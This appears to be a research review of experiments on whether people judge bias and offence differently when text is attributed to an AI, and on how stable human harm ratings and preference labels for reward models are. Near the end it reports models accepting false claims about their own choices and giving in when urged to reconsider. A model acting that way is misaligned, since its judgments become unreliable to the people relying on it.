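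Whether people see bias in a text also depends on who they think wrote it. In 2006, Gunther and Liebhart gave people with strong views about genetically modified food the same text, attributed to either a journalist or a student. Readers saw a hostile slant when the text was attributed to the journalist but not when it was attributed to the student, perhaps because they don't expect a student's essay to sway the public. If so, we would expect people to be more suspicious of a popular chatbot than of a student.

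The machine heuristic predicts that the same words will seem less biased from a machine. S. Shyam Sundar proposed it in 2008. People who use it assume that if a machine chose a news story, then "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". The idea grew out of a 2001 experiment by Sundar and Nass, in which readers rated news more highly when they believed a computer had selected it. But Waddell (2025) points out in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that the computer did better than a human editor only on quality, and not on credibility, liking or how representative the news seemed. So the heuristic began as a plausible guess with rather thin support.

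Cloudy, Banks and Bowman studied hostile media perception in an experiment that Waddell reviews. They showed people with views on abortion a Facebook preview of a news story attributed to either an AI or a human journalist. Attributing the story to an AI made readers think more about machine objectivity, and readers who did so saw less hostile bias. The reduction was greatest among people with the most extreme attitudes. However, the preview was only a neutral headline about a new report on abortion and contained no arguments to object to.

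*Ai journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022) reports two further experiments by the same researchers, with 235 and 279 American adults. In both, AI authorship was linked to lower perceived bias through the machine heuristic. This indirect effect depended on how far the reader's politics were from the source's, but in different ways for coverage of abortion and of COVID-19 vaccine mandates.

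These are all indirect effects, meaning estimates of how much influence passes along one particular chain. They can exist even when the groups don't differ overall. If the AI's name lowers perceived bias by 0.2 points because machines seem objective, but raises it by 0.2 points because readers distrust whoever programmed the machine, readers will see just as much bias as before. The effect through the machine heuristic would still be real, but the overall difference is what matters for counting failures.

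Two preregistered experiments published in 2025 used a full article to measure the overall difference between reactions to human and AI authorship. The researchers ran them in the United States in September and November 2022 and analysed answers from 408 and 789 people. Everyone read the same article, supposedly from *USA Today*, with three arguments for gun regulation and three against. The byline named a human journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both.

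On a seven-point scale, readers saw 0.53 points less hostile bias in JAMIE's article than in Charlie Miller's in the first experiment, and 0.38 points less in the second. Divided by the spread of the scores, these differences give a *d* of about 0.38 and 0.27, respectively. When the byline named both authors, perceived bias did not differ significantly overall from when it named Charlie Miller alone, possibly because readers imagined the journalist picking the facts that suited him from whatever the AI supplied.

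The researchers expected the AI's name to help most among people who liked AI. They found the reverse:

| Reader's attitude towards AI | Change in perceived bias with JAMIE as author, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| Moderate | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| Positive | −0.25 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

The researchers suggest that sceptics were pleasantly surprised that an AI could write such a professional article. The result may instead come from a scoring error. In the published description, the attitude scale runs from 1 for agreement with statements like "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind" to 7 for disagreement. If the researchers did not reverse these scores before the analysis, the labels in the table are the wrong way round and their original prediction was right. The data are public, so someone could check whether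 the scores were reversed.

The researchers excluded everyone who couldn't identify the author afterwards, about a fifth of participants in each experiment. This ensured that the remaining readers had noticed the byline, but it can undo the random assignment if different kinds of people notice different bylines. In the first experiment, 151 people remained in JAMIE's group and 125 in Charlie Miller's. The difference may be due to chance, but the two groups may also have differed in more than the byline.

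### When the effect doesn't appear

Waddell ran a larger single experiment in July 2023, with 820 Americans. They read about the weather or the stock market under the byline "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some versions gave only the figures, while others added a political claim, either that high temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies had helped the market.

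Perceived bias averaged 3.11 out of 7 for the algorithm and 3.22 for the human, a difference that was not statistically significant (*d* of about 0.06). Adding a political claim did not make the author matter more, even among people with strong views on the issue. Participants' agreement that a story by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias averaged only 2.89 out of 7, so most people rejected this machine heuristic when it was stated explicitly. They might still use this mental shortcut without noticing.

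The results conflict less than their differing statistical significance suggests. All three comparisons favour the machine, and the 95 per cent interval for Waddell's *d*, about −0.07 to 0.20, overlaps with the intervals of both gun experiments. An average that gives more weight to the more precise results is about 0.2 in the machine's favour. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the machine's version would see less bias than a randomly chosen reader of the human's version about 55 times in 100. This figure is rough because the gun experiments measured hostility towards the reader's own side, while Waddell asked whether the article was biased at all.

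Some of the disagreement in this field may arise because many readers don't notice the byline. Waddell told half of the participants who the author was before they started reading, and about 98 per cent of them remembered it, compared with no more than 53 per cent of the other half. Many earlier experiments did not report whether readers had noticed the author, so a finding of no difference could mean either that the author did not affect readers' judgements or that half the readers did not know who it was. People using a chatbot almost certainly know that a machine produced the text, so the groups that Waddell told in advance are the better guide to complaints about chatbots.

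### Less biased and less liked

Among people who knew the author in advance, trust in the article averaged 4.57 out of 7 for the algorithm and 5.10 for Blake Campbell, and perceived authenticity averaged 4.40 and 5.19. Across all participants, Waddell found no significant difference on most measures, and the significant differences favored the human.

Waddell's figures show how a machine label can help and hurt at once. The algorithm's byline raised agreement with the machine heuristic by 0.20 points, and each point of agreement went with 0.10 of a point more credibility, which gives a gain of 0.02. The byline lowered perceived bias by 0.09 points, and each point of perceived bias went with 0.43 of a point less credibility, for a gain of 0.04. Everything else about the byline cost the article 0.27 points:

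$$0.02 + 0.04 - 0.27 = -0.21$$

This is almost exactly the 0.20 difference in average credibility that Waddell observed. The two gains are too small to distinguish from zero, so they are weak evidence for the machine heuristic. The loss is large enough to distinguish from zero, and it reflects something readers disliked about the algorithm other than bias.

In an experiment on political news reported in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people liked and trusted human journalists more but thought AI journalists less biased. For *Does Polarizing News Become Less Polarizing When Written by an AI?*, Wischnewski and Krämer had 508 people read an article for or against gender-neutral language, attributed to either a reporter called Kim Haas or an algorithm called AlgoInfo. Readers thought AlgoInfo as competent as Haas but less trustworthy, and found the article equally credible under either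 name.

Wischnewski and Krämer also found that readers felt less enthusiasm, but no less anger, when the author was a machine. This doesn't fit the outrage deficit very well, though anger at an article's politics is different from anger at discrimination. It fits better with the older experiments on rejection and conversation, in which people were also less warm towards a machine but not clearly less annoyed by it.

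The dislike is much stronger when people compare two texts side by side. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments of paired texts, one written by a person and one by a language model. The texts were rephrased encyclopedia introductions, summaries of news articles, and short persuasive essays. Some raters saw no labels, some saw the correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and some saw the labels swapped.

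| Task | Chose the human's text, no labels | Chose it with correct labels | Chose it with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Raters slightly preferred the model's texts when nothing was labeled, and they were little or no better than chance at guessing which ones the model had written. When the texts were labeled, raters mostly chose whichever one was marked as human, even if the model had written it.

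The Bradley–Terry formula can separate the label from the content. Let *C* be the lead in score that the human's text has because of its content, and *L* the lead that any text gets from having the human label when its rival has the AI label. For rephrasing, a win rate of 64.8 per cent corresponds to a lead of 0.61, and one of 31.6 per cent to a lead of −0.77:

$$C + L = 0.61 \qquad C - L = -0.77$$

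For rephrased texts, the label effect *L* is 0.69 and the content effect *C* is −0.08. For persuasion, *L* is 0.67 and *C* is −0.10, and for summaries they are 0.81 and −0.37. If two rephrased texts were equally good, readers would choose the one with the human label about two times in three.

The study's design may partly explain why the effect is so large. Raters who see "Human Generated" beside "AI Generated" can easily guess what the study is about. In Waddell's study, by contrast, about half of the readers who had not been told about the author in advance could not recall a single byline. The raters who saw the paired labels were also choosing the more readable, informative or persuasive text, and were not asked whether anything was biased or offensive.

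General ratings can mislead anyone who uses them to find bias. Suppose a company shows two groups the same chatbot answer about gun laws, telling one that a machine wrote it and the other that a person did. The first group might like the answer less but see slightly less slant in it. If the company treats low satisfaction as a sign of bias, it will wrongly conclude that the machine label makes people see more bias.

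### Offensive words under another name

*TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known comparison for offence. The researchers used GPT-3, an early large language model, to generate roughly 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups. Half of the statements were meant to be toxic, and almost none contained slurs or swearing. The researchers then had 156 people check 792 of the statements, with three people checking each one.

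For each statement, raters guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. They then scored how harmful it would be if an AI had written it, and how harmful if a person had, from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive). The researchers thought raters might hold machines to a different standard, but found no significant difference. A statement that an article on LGBTQ+ issues needn't mention trans people averaged 4.0 as an AI's words and 4.3 as a person's. Three other examples they print each got the same score in both cases.

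If people openly believed that a slur from a machine doesn't count, these questions would probably have revealed it. But they are a poor test of how people react. The same rater gave both scores, one straight after the other, and most people who have just rated a statement 4 will want a reason to rate the same words 2. The raters also had to imagine at least one of the two authors. Someone can sincerely say that a forgotten birthday is equally rude from a friend and from a colleague, yet be hurt only when the friend forgets.

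Sorting the statements by the raters' guesses about authorship would not solve the problem, because those guesses depend on the text. Most raters took about 90 per cent of the statements for human writing, and they made this mistake slightly more often with toxic statements (92.9 per cent) than with harmless ones (90.2 per cent). The few statements that raters attributed to an AI were probably odd in some way, perhaps clumsy or vague, and clumsiness could affect how harmful they seemed. When a researcher assigns the author at random, such differences even out.

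*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports a marketing experiment in which 157 Americans read about Qualtronics, an electronics company raising money for the World Health Organization during the pandemic. Its advertisement used the offensive slogan "Destroy the Chinese Virus". Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that the company's managers had designed the advertisement, and the other half read that computer algorithms had. In both versions, customers complained, and the company apologised and changed the slogan.

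Participants could then donate part of their 150-cent fee to the charity through Qualtronics. They gave an average of 20.7 cents when the algorithms had produced the slogan and 7.8 cents when the managers had (*d* = 0.38). The words were identical and the money was real, so this is some of the best evidence that people are more lenient about offensive language from a machine.

This evidence is still indirect because a donation measures goodwill towards the company, not how offensive the slogan seemed. Participants in the algorithm group also still thought that a human at Qualtronics had caused the mistake, rating this at 5.81 out of 7, only slightly below the other group's 6.29. Perhaps they imagined a careless programmer, while the other group imagined a prejudiced manager. If so, the experiment compared reactions to two kinds of people and is weak evidence of how people judge a machine.

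Ludlage's experiment with rude chat partners comes closer to testing a direct insult, but it was small and its wording was not fixed, so it does little more than justify a larger experiment.

### Prejudice in a decision

In *Racism, responsibility and autonomy in HCI*, 334 people read the same story about plainly racist crime predictions, randomly attributed to either a person or an AI. The experiment concerned how much autonomy and responsibility the predictor seemed to have, so it is more relevant to blame than to offence.

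In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) asked people how much discrimination they saw in a news report, a more useful question for counting alignment failures. In their first study, 337 people in Türkiye each read one of three invented reports, about sexism by AI systems, sexism by "industry experts" or farming. On average, they rated the discrimination against women at 5.80 out of 7 for the AI and 6.06 for the experts, which is not a significant difference. But they thought the AI was less of a threat to women than the experts were, and a second study in the United States found the same.

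So people may recognise discrimination by an AI but worry about it less. In the AeonTech study, by contrast, people were nine points out of 100 less likely to agree that the algorithm had treated men and women differently. The conflict is mild, because the Turkish study's difference of 0.26 on a seven-point scale is about 4 points out of 100 in the same direction, and the study was too small to rule out a difference of 9 points.

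*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) presents a more serious conflict. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman's team found the opposite when they measured perceived prejudice in hiring. Bigman worked on both projects, so a difference between rival laboratories can't explain the conflict. Something in the stories or the questions must be able to reverse the effect, so it isn't safe to assume that a machine always seems less prejudiced than a person.

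### A name, a conversation and a mind of its own

Unlike the software in most of these experiments, a chatbot is designed to seem like a person. Srinivasan and Abi tested several features that could make an algorithm seem more human. In each experiment, participants read about a company's mistake and then rated the company from 1 (least favourable) to 7 (most favourable).

| Mistake | Made by a person | Made by a plain algorithm | Made by an algorithm with the extra feature |
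|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lose money on investments | 3.63 | 4.25 | 3.74 (called "Charles") |
| Offensive posts appear in Twitter timelines | 4.20 | 4.76 | 4.21 (learns from data) |
| Customers buy expensive clothes that don't suit them | 3.37 to 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.41 (works with the customer) |

People judged the company less harshly when a plain algorithm made the mistake than when a person did. This leniency disappeared if the algorithm had a name, learned from data or worked with the customer. Compared with the plain algorithm, a name lowered opinions of the company by a *d* of about 0.28, and either of the other features lowered them by about 0.36. None of the features made people significantly harsher than they were about a human's mistake.

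This is inflation compared with a plainer machine and no clear change compared with a person, as CASA predicts. It also fits the Chinese experiments, in which humanlike features removed about half of people's leniency. It does not fit the American hiring experiment, in which a humanlike description made no difference to outrage. However, that experiment measured anger at the algorithm's actions, whereas Srinivasan and Abi measured opinions of the company.

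They explain their results by agency, arguing that people think a humanlike algorithm is more capable of intending and acting, and so hold it more responsible and blame the company more. The experiment with Charles only partly supports this. Participants gave nearly the same rating for how human the source of the mistake was, 4.15 out of 7 for the nameless algorithm and 4.26 for Charles. The name changed opinions and donations without making the algorithm seem noticeably more human. CASA's defenders might see this as a sign that people respond to a name without thinking. It could also mean that participants found it silly to call investment software Charles.

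The pattern reversed only when the mistake involved judging character. Srinivasan and Abi told 400 people that a university had wrongly rejected hundreds of Asian American applicants. In one version, the mistake was to use test scores that were too low, and people rated the university higher on average when an algorithm was responsible (4.46) than when employees were (3.99). In the other version, the mistake was to give Asian Americans low marks for traits such as likability, courage and kindness, and people rated the university lower when an algorithm was responsible (3.76) than when employees were (4.28; *d* = 0.31).

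People seem to think that a machine should not judge who is kind. The tip about the silver also judges character, because it calls people from one region dishonest. This experiment is therefore the best reason in the research to expect more anger, at least towards the company, if the tip came from a chatbot than if it came from a person. But it is only one experiment, and its two versions differ in more than subjectivity, since low marks for kindness sound like an insult and wrong test scores sound like a clerical error.

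Most chatbots have all four of the features that reduced or reversed leniency: they have a name, learn from data, work by conversation, and answer requests for opinions. The leniency in the hiring studies may therefore not extend to chatbots. No experiment has combined the features, so it is unclear whether their effects add up or whether one feature is enough to remove the leniency.

The user's mood may matter too. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of research on chatbots, cites evidence that angry customers judge a company more severely if its chatbot is humanlike. The man who complained about the tip was already furious when he wrote to the company, so a chatbot with a human name and a chatty manner might have made his complaint harsher.

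For people who aren't angry, a humanlike manner can make prejudice more convincing. *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 990 people in which women believed more strongly in the false stereotype that men are better at mathematics when an animation made a chatbot appear to be typing. The animation seemed to have this effect by making the chatbot appear more human. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among conservative women in two preregistered experiments with 2,065 people.

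If a humanlike chatbot persuades more people of a stereotype, the same words do more harm, and a rater is right to score them more severely. But people who believe the stereotype have no reason to complain about it, so a more humanlike chatbot could draw fewer complaints overall, even as the complaints from people who reject the stereotype could be angrier.

### The directions together

People usually judge a machine less harshly than a person for bias and offence, or about as harshly. The exceptions are the studies by Surdel and colleagues and the experiment on judgments of character. In the marketing experiments, people judged a humanlike machine more harshly than a plainer one. Apart from judgments of bias, people tend to prefer texts by human authors, whether or not they see any bias in them. Most of the evidence on bias comes from news and hiring, and there is much less evidence on offensive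 wording.

In the table, "milder" means that people saw less bias or harm, or were kinder to whoever was responsible.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Direction for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, Banks and Bowman | AI or human journalist, abortion headline | Hostile bias, through the machine heuristic | Milder |
| *Ai journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* | AI or human journalist, two experiments | Hostile bias, through the machine heuristic | Milder in both |
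| Gun-regulation experiments | AI or human byline, full article | Hostile bias | Milder (*d* = 0.38 and 0.27) |
| Waddell | Algorithm or human byline | Perceived bias | No clear difference (*d* = 0.06) |
| Waddell | Algorithm or human byline | Trust in the article | Less trusted |
| *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* | AI or human journalist | Bias; liking and trust | Less biased, but less liked and trusted |
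| Wischnewski and Krämer | Algorithm or human reporter | Credibility; trust in the author | Equally credible, but less trusted |
| Zhu and colleagues | "AI Generated" or "Human Generated" label | Preferred text | Less preferred |
| Hartvigsen and colleagues | Imagined AI or human author | Harm of a statement | No clear difference |
| Srinivasan and Abi | Algorithms or managers, offensive slogan | Donations through the company | Milder (*d* = 0.38) |
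| Srinivasan and Abi | Algorithm or employees, judgments of character | Opinion of the university | Harsher (*d* = 0.31) |
| Srinivasan and Abi | Named or nameless algorithm | Opinion of the company | Harsher for the named one (*d* = 0.28) |
| Akay and colleagues | AI systems or industry experts | Recognising discrimination; threat to women | No clear difference in recognition; less threatening |
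| Surdel and colleagues | Algorithm or human, same discriminatory act | Sexist motive | Harsher |
| Ludlage | Rude partner, supposedly a chatbot or a human | Negative feelings | No clear difference |

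## Whether ratings of harm and offence are stable enough to be measurements

The view that offence is evidence of harm requires ratings to depend on the remark being rated. If a rater calls the chatbot's tip about the silver harmful on Monday and fine on Thursday, at least one of those ratings depended more on when it was given than on the tip.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. In the best case, the rating reflects a settled judgment. The rater has thought for years that it's wrong to call people thieves because of where they come from, and she would give the same answer next week or on a differently worded form. Other raters form a judgment on the spot. Someone who has never considered what a chatbot should say about a cleaner may base the rating on whichever they notice first, the friendly tone or the slander. A rating can also be an artefact of the task, as when a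 rater thinks 10 means harmless but it means very harmful. And some raters have no opinion but answer because the form requires it.

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on. People seem to do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Judgments that people construct on the spot are sensitive to wording, so people choose differently depending on whether a treatment is described as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate. A paid rater has to choose an answer even without an opinion, whereas the man who complained about the tip probably had one, since he complained without being asked.

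To tell these kinds apart, researchers can ask again later, reword the question, change the order, or compare answers about similar cases. Someone with a settled judgment should answer much the same way each time. But these tests can't identify a rater who always misreads "harmful" as "illegal", because that rater's answers will also be consistent.

### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. They searched for near-duplicates that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 pairs, or 20 per cent. However, in 70 of the 136 the prompts were identical but the replies were not, so the rater may simply have liked one reply better. Only 44 pairs matched exactly in prompt, reply and model. The researchers judged for themselves what each of these contained:

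| What the ratings seemed to contain | Cases | One person's scores for the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite answer to "Hello" |
| A judgment constructed on the spot | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model |
| An artefact of the task | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that just repeated the user's words |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

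These cases are less informative about offence than they look. The researchers chose "no opinion" when they couldn't imagine what preference a rater might have, so they unsurprisingly chose it for all 18 greetings and pleasantries. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved ethics or politics. Because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings, the 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these requests equivalent apart from the wording. In 17 per cent of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms,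 and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate the boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Such swings matter when they change the average. For a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22 per cent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the swings cancelled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, a gap of 15 points even after averaging over about 90 people. Adding raters would fix the problem of individual swings but would not remove a gap like this one. Still, the milder version asked how to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like an engineer's question, so some of the gap may reflect a reasonable reading of the words.

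*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether ratings of offence are stable. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 texts as offensive or not offensive, then labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their own first label 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. Two different workers agreed 68.3 per cent of the time.

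With some simple algebra, we can use these figures to separate changes of mind from lasting differences between people. Suppose that on any given day one rater has a chance *p* of calling a text offensive, and another has a chance *q*. Then:

$$P(\text{two raters differ}) = P(\text{one rater changes}) + (p - q)^2$$

The middle term is the average for the two raters. Two raters differed 31.7 per cent of the time, and a single rater changed their own answer 25.6 per cent of the time, which leaves about 6 percentage points for lasting differences between raters. So about four-fifths of the disagreement in this experiment could come from raters' own inconsistency. This assumes that raters didn't remember their first answers. If some did, their judgments were even less steady than they appeared.

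If raters often change their own answers about what is offensive, a disagreement between them may not reflect a clash of values. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers had picked texts that earlier raters disagreed about. People are surely more consistent about obvious insults. Ratings of offence also weren't unusually unstable. When the same workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, which is supposed to be a matter of logic, they repeated their answers only 72.6 per cent of the time. The inconsistency wasn't due to a small group of careless workers, since even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5 per cent of their labels across all the tasks.

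Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to distinguish ambiguous texts from matters of opinion by comparing how often annotators agreed with each other and how often they agreed with themselves. But two trained researchers who sorted the texts by hand barely agreed with each other, and the final sorting had no clear relation to the agreement figures. Few others have tried this comparison, because few collect the data. Only 56 of more than 80,000 publications in a large archive of language-processing research reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

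Individual ratings can be unstable and still produce a stable measurement if enough people are asked. If everyone has a 70 per cent chance of calling a remark offensive on a given day, each person's answers on two different days will disagree 42 per cent of the time. A panel of three will find the remark offensive by majority vote on 78 per cent of days, and a panel of 100 will do so practically every day.

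### Noise or people?

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters tended to be more lenient. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Dropping these raters therefore shifts the results as well as removing noise. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

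Their detailed results support smaller numbers. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, they simulated panels of five raters. Panels from the more consistent half reversed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The headline figure may come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7 per cent.

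Even 11 per cent is probably more than a company would see with ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, for which a small shift in ratings is enough to reverse a verdict. Some verdicts would flip with any change of panel, so the effect of filtering is unclear unless the filtered panel is compared with a randomly chosen half of the raters.

A bigger problem is what "inconsistency" means here. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The measure is instead the spread of a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with the spread in random groups of that person's scores:

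$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of scores}}$$

A rater counts as consistent if their ratio is well below 1. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. Ann's ratings are 80, 80, 85, 85 and 90, and Ben's are 5, 30, 50, 80 and 95. If the variance in random groups is 1,000 for both, dividing the variance of each rater's five ratings by 1,000 gives a ratio of about 0.02 for Ann and 1.3 for Ben.

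Ben therefore counts as highly inconsistent, but he may just be better at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones. Ann's average is also much higher than Ben's, at 84 against 52. If many raters resemble Ann or Ben, the more consistent raters will also tend to be stricter, even though nobody is answering at random. A company that filtered its raters by this measure might think it was cleaning its data when it was replacing people who judge case by case with people who object to whole topics.

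Ghafouri and colleagues treat the ratio as a sign of weak or missing preferences, but they leave open whether filtering by it would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so filtering by it probably wouldn't exclude one recognisable group.

Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings in almost the opposite way, arguing that disagreement is not simply noise because raters' traits help to predict it. People with more experience of toxic behaviour online, for instance, gave higher harm ratings. But traits alone explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, and about 7 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27 per cent. Most of the remaining variation could reflect either passing whims or settled convictions that no questionnaire covered, and we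 would need repeated ratings to distinguish them.

### Choices that people don't defend

In a choice-blindness experiment, the researcher secretly replaces a person's choice with the option they rejected and sees whether they notice. In the original version, people who chose between two faces noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied this method to the kind of comparison used to train reward models.

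Fifty people each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each pair. For half of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a page that showed only one reply, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 182 of the 200 swaps (91 per cent), and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

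One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose a reply that mentioned the planet Venus, then saw the other reply, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this second reply as "specific and accurate".

That example is not typical. Only 21 per cent of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped reply, while 34.5 per cent fitted the reply the person had chosen. Another 35.5 per cent were too vague to tell, like "Good response. I like it", and the remaining 9 per cent pointed out the swap. People counted as noticing only if they wrote that this wasn't the reply they had selected. Some may have suspected a technical fault but not mentioned it because they were there to finish a paid task. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

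Wu replies that silent suspicion makes no difference, because a company records only the label. But the company records it when the rater chooses, and nobody swaps it afterwards. The experiment shows that people don't hold on to their choices very firmly, but that doesn't mean they choose arbitrarily. Someone can pick the better of two melons for good reasons and still not notice if the grocer bags the other one.

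Participants also saw ordinary pairs of replies from a public training set, and they judged which reply was better, not whether either was offensive. In an earlier experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. If the company showed the man the reference without the tip and asked why it had upset him, he would almost certainly object.

### How much label noise matters

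Wu then tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. A program reversed a random share of the labels on about 160,000 pairs of replies before training. The signal was the average gap between the model's scores for the preferred and the rejected reply. In a small model, it halved when 16.3 per cent of the labels were wrong, and in a larger one, when 32.6 per cent were.

Accuracy, meaning how often the model gives the preferred reply the higher score, barely moved. In the small model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed, and by 2.5 points with 20 per cent. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If raters prefer reply A with probability *p*, and a share *s* of the labels is reversed at random, the model sees A win with probability:

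$$p' = (1 - s)\,p + s\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose 90 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and a fifth of the labels are reversed. A then wins 74 per cent of the time, and its lead in score falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. A is still ahead, and accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead, so a company that checks accuracy alone could miss a lot of noise in its labels.

How alarming this is depends on how many real choices are arbitrary, which the experiment didn't measure. A rater who tosses a coin picks the wrong reply half the time, so about a third of all choices would have to be coin tosses for 16.3 per cent of labels to be wrong, and about two-thirds for 32.6 per cent. These errors would be in addition to whatever noise the original labels contained.

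Which pairs are mislabelled also matters. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps in score nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it largely intact. People presumably choose most arbitrarily when two replies are close, so unreliable labels may do the most damage when the remarks are mildly demeaning.

Replacing human raters with language models wouldn't necessarily make the ratings more stable. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time. One of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 1.5 per cent of the false claims, but 51.7 per cent when its earlier answer contained no reasoning to look back at. When the experimenter disagreed with a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave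 in 91 per cent of the time. Newer models may give in less often.

### Order, wording and fatigue

The design of a form affects everyone who fills it in. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of the same task, using the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. Only the layout and order differed:

| How annotators gave the two labels | Offensive | Hate speech |
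|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

A company that switched from the single screen to the last version would record 74 more offensive labels per 1,000 judgments, with no change in the tweets. This elicitation effect is about as large as some of the source effects that researchers have looked for. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest labels of both kinds, but nobody knows which version is closest to what people really think.

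The effect carried over slightly into models trained on the labels. When the researchers tested the models on tweets labelled under all five designs, the model trained on single-screen labels was the worst at recognising offensive language, with 77 per cent balanced accuracy compared with 79 or 80 per cent for the others.

The last two rows also show that annotators found less offensive language when they looked for it in the second round rather than the first, and the same was true of hate speech. Fatigue may explain this, but the annotators had also just judged the same tweets for something else, which could have changed their standards.

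Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn's *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* found in three datasets that an annotator's judgment of an item also depended partly on the item before it. A poor item could make the next one look better or worse. A rater who has just read a string of vicious insults might therefore find the tip about the silver mild, or might be primed to see malice in it.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gave the tweets from the layout experiment to seven language models in 12 versions of the task, and concluded that the models were also sensitive to the design. Research on differences between groups of raters often leaves out such effects. For example, *Who and What?* (2026) studies how annotators' characteristics affect labels for offensive language, but doesn't account for item order, the set-up of the task or how often annotators give the same label when they rate an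 item again.

### The rater's mood

There is much less evidence about mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that developers audit training data for the effects of "rater state", meaning a rater's emotions, attention and self-control while working. They suggest that raters who spend their days reading about abuse and suicide may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort over replies that move on to advice.

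They illustrate how a shared mood could survive averaging. If a share *f* of the ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring the comforting reply by *δ*, the overall preference becomes:

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If the chance of preferring the comforting reply rises by 15 percentage points in a fifth of ratings, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't correct it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this split gives the comforting reply a score lead of about 0.12. Training can then amplify the lead if the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak. In the ideal case, a penalty strength of 0.1 would more than triple the comforting reply's odds against its rival.

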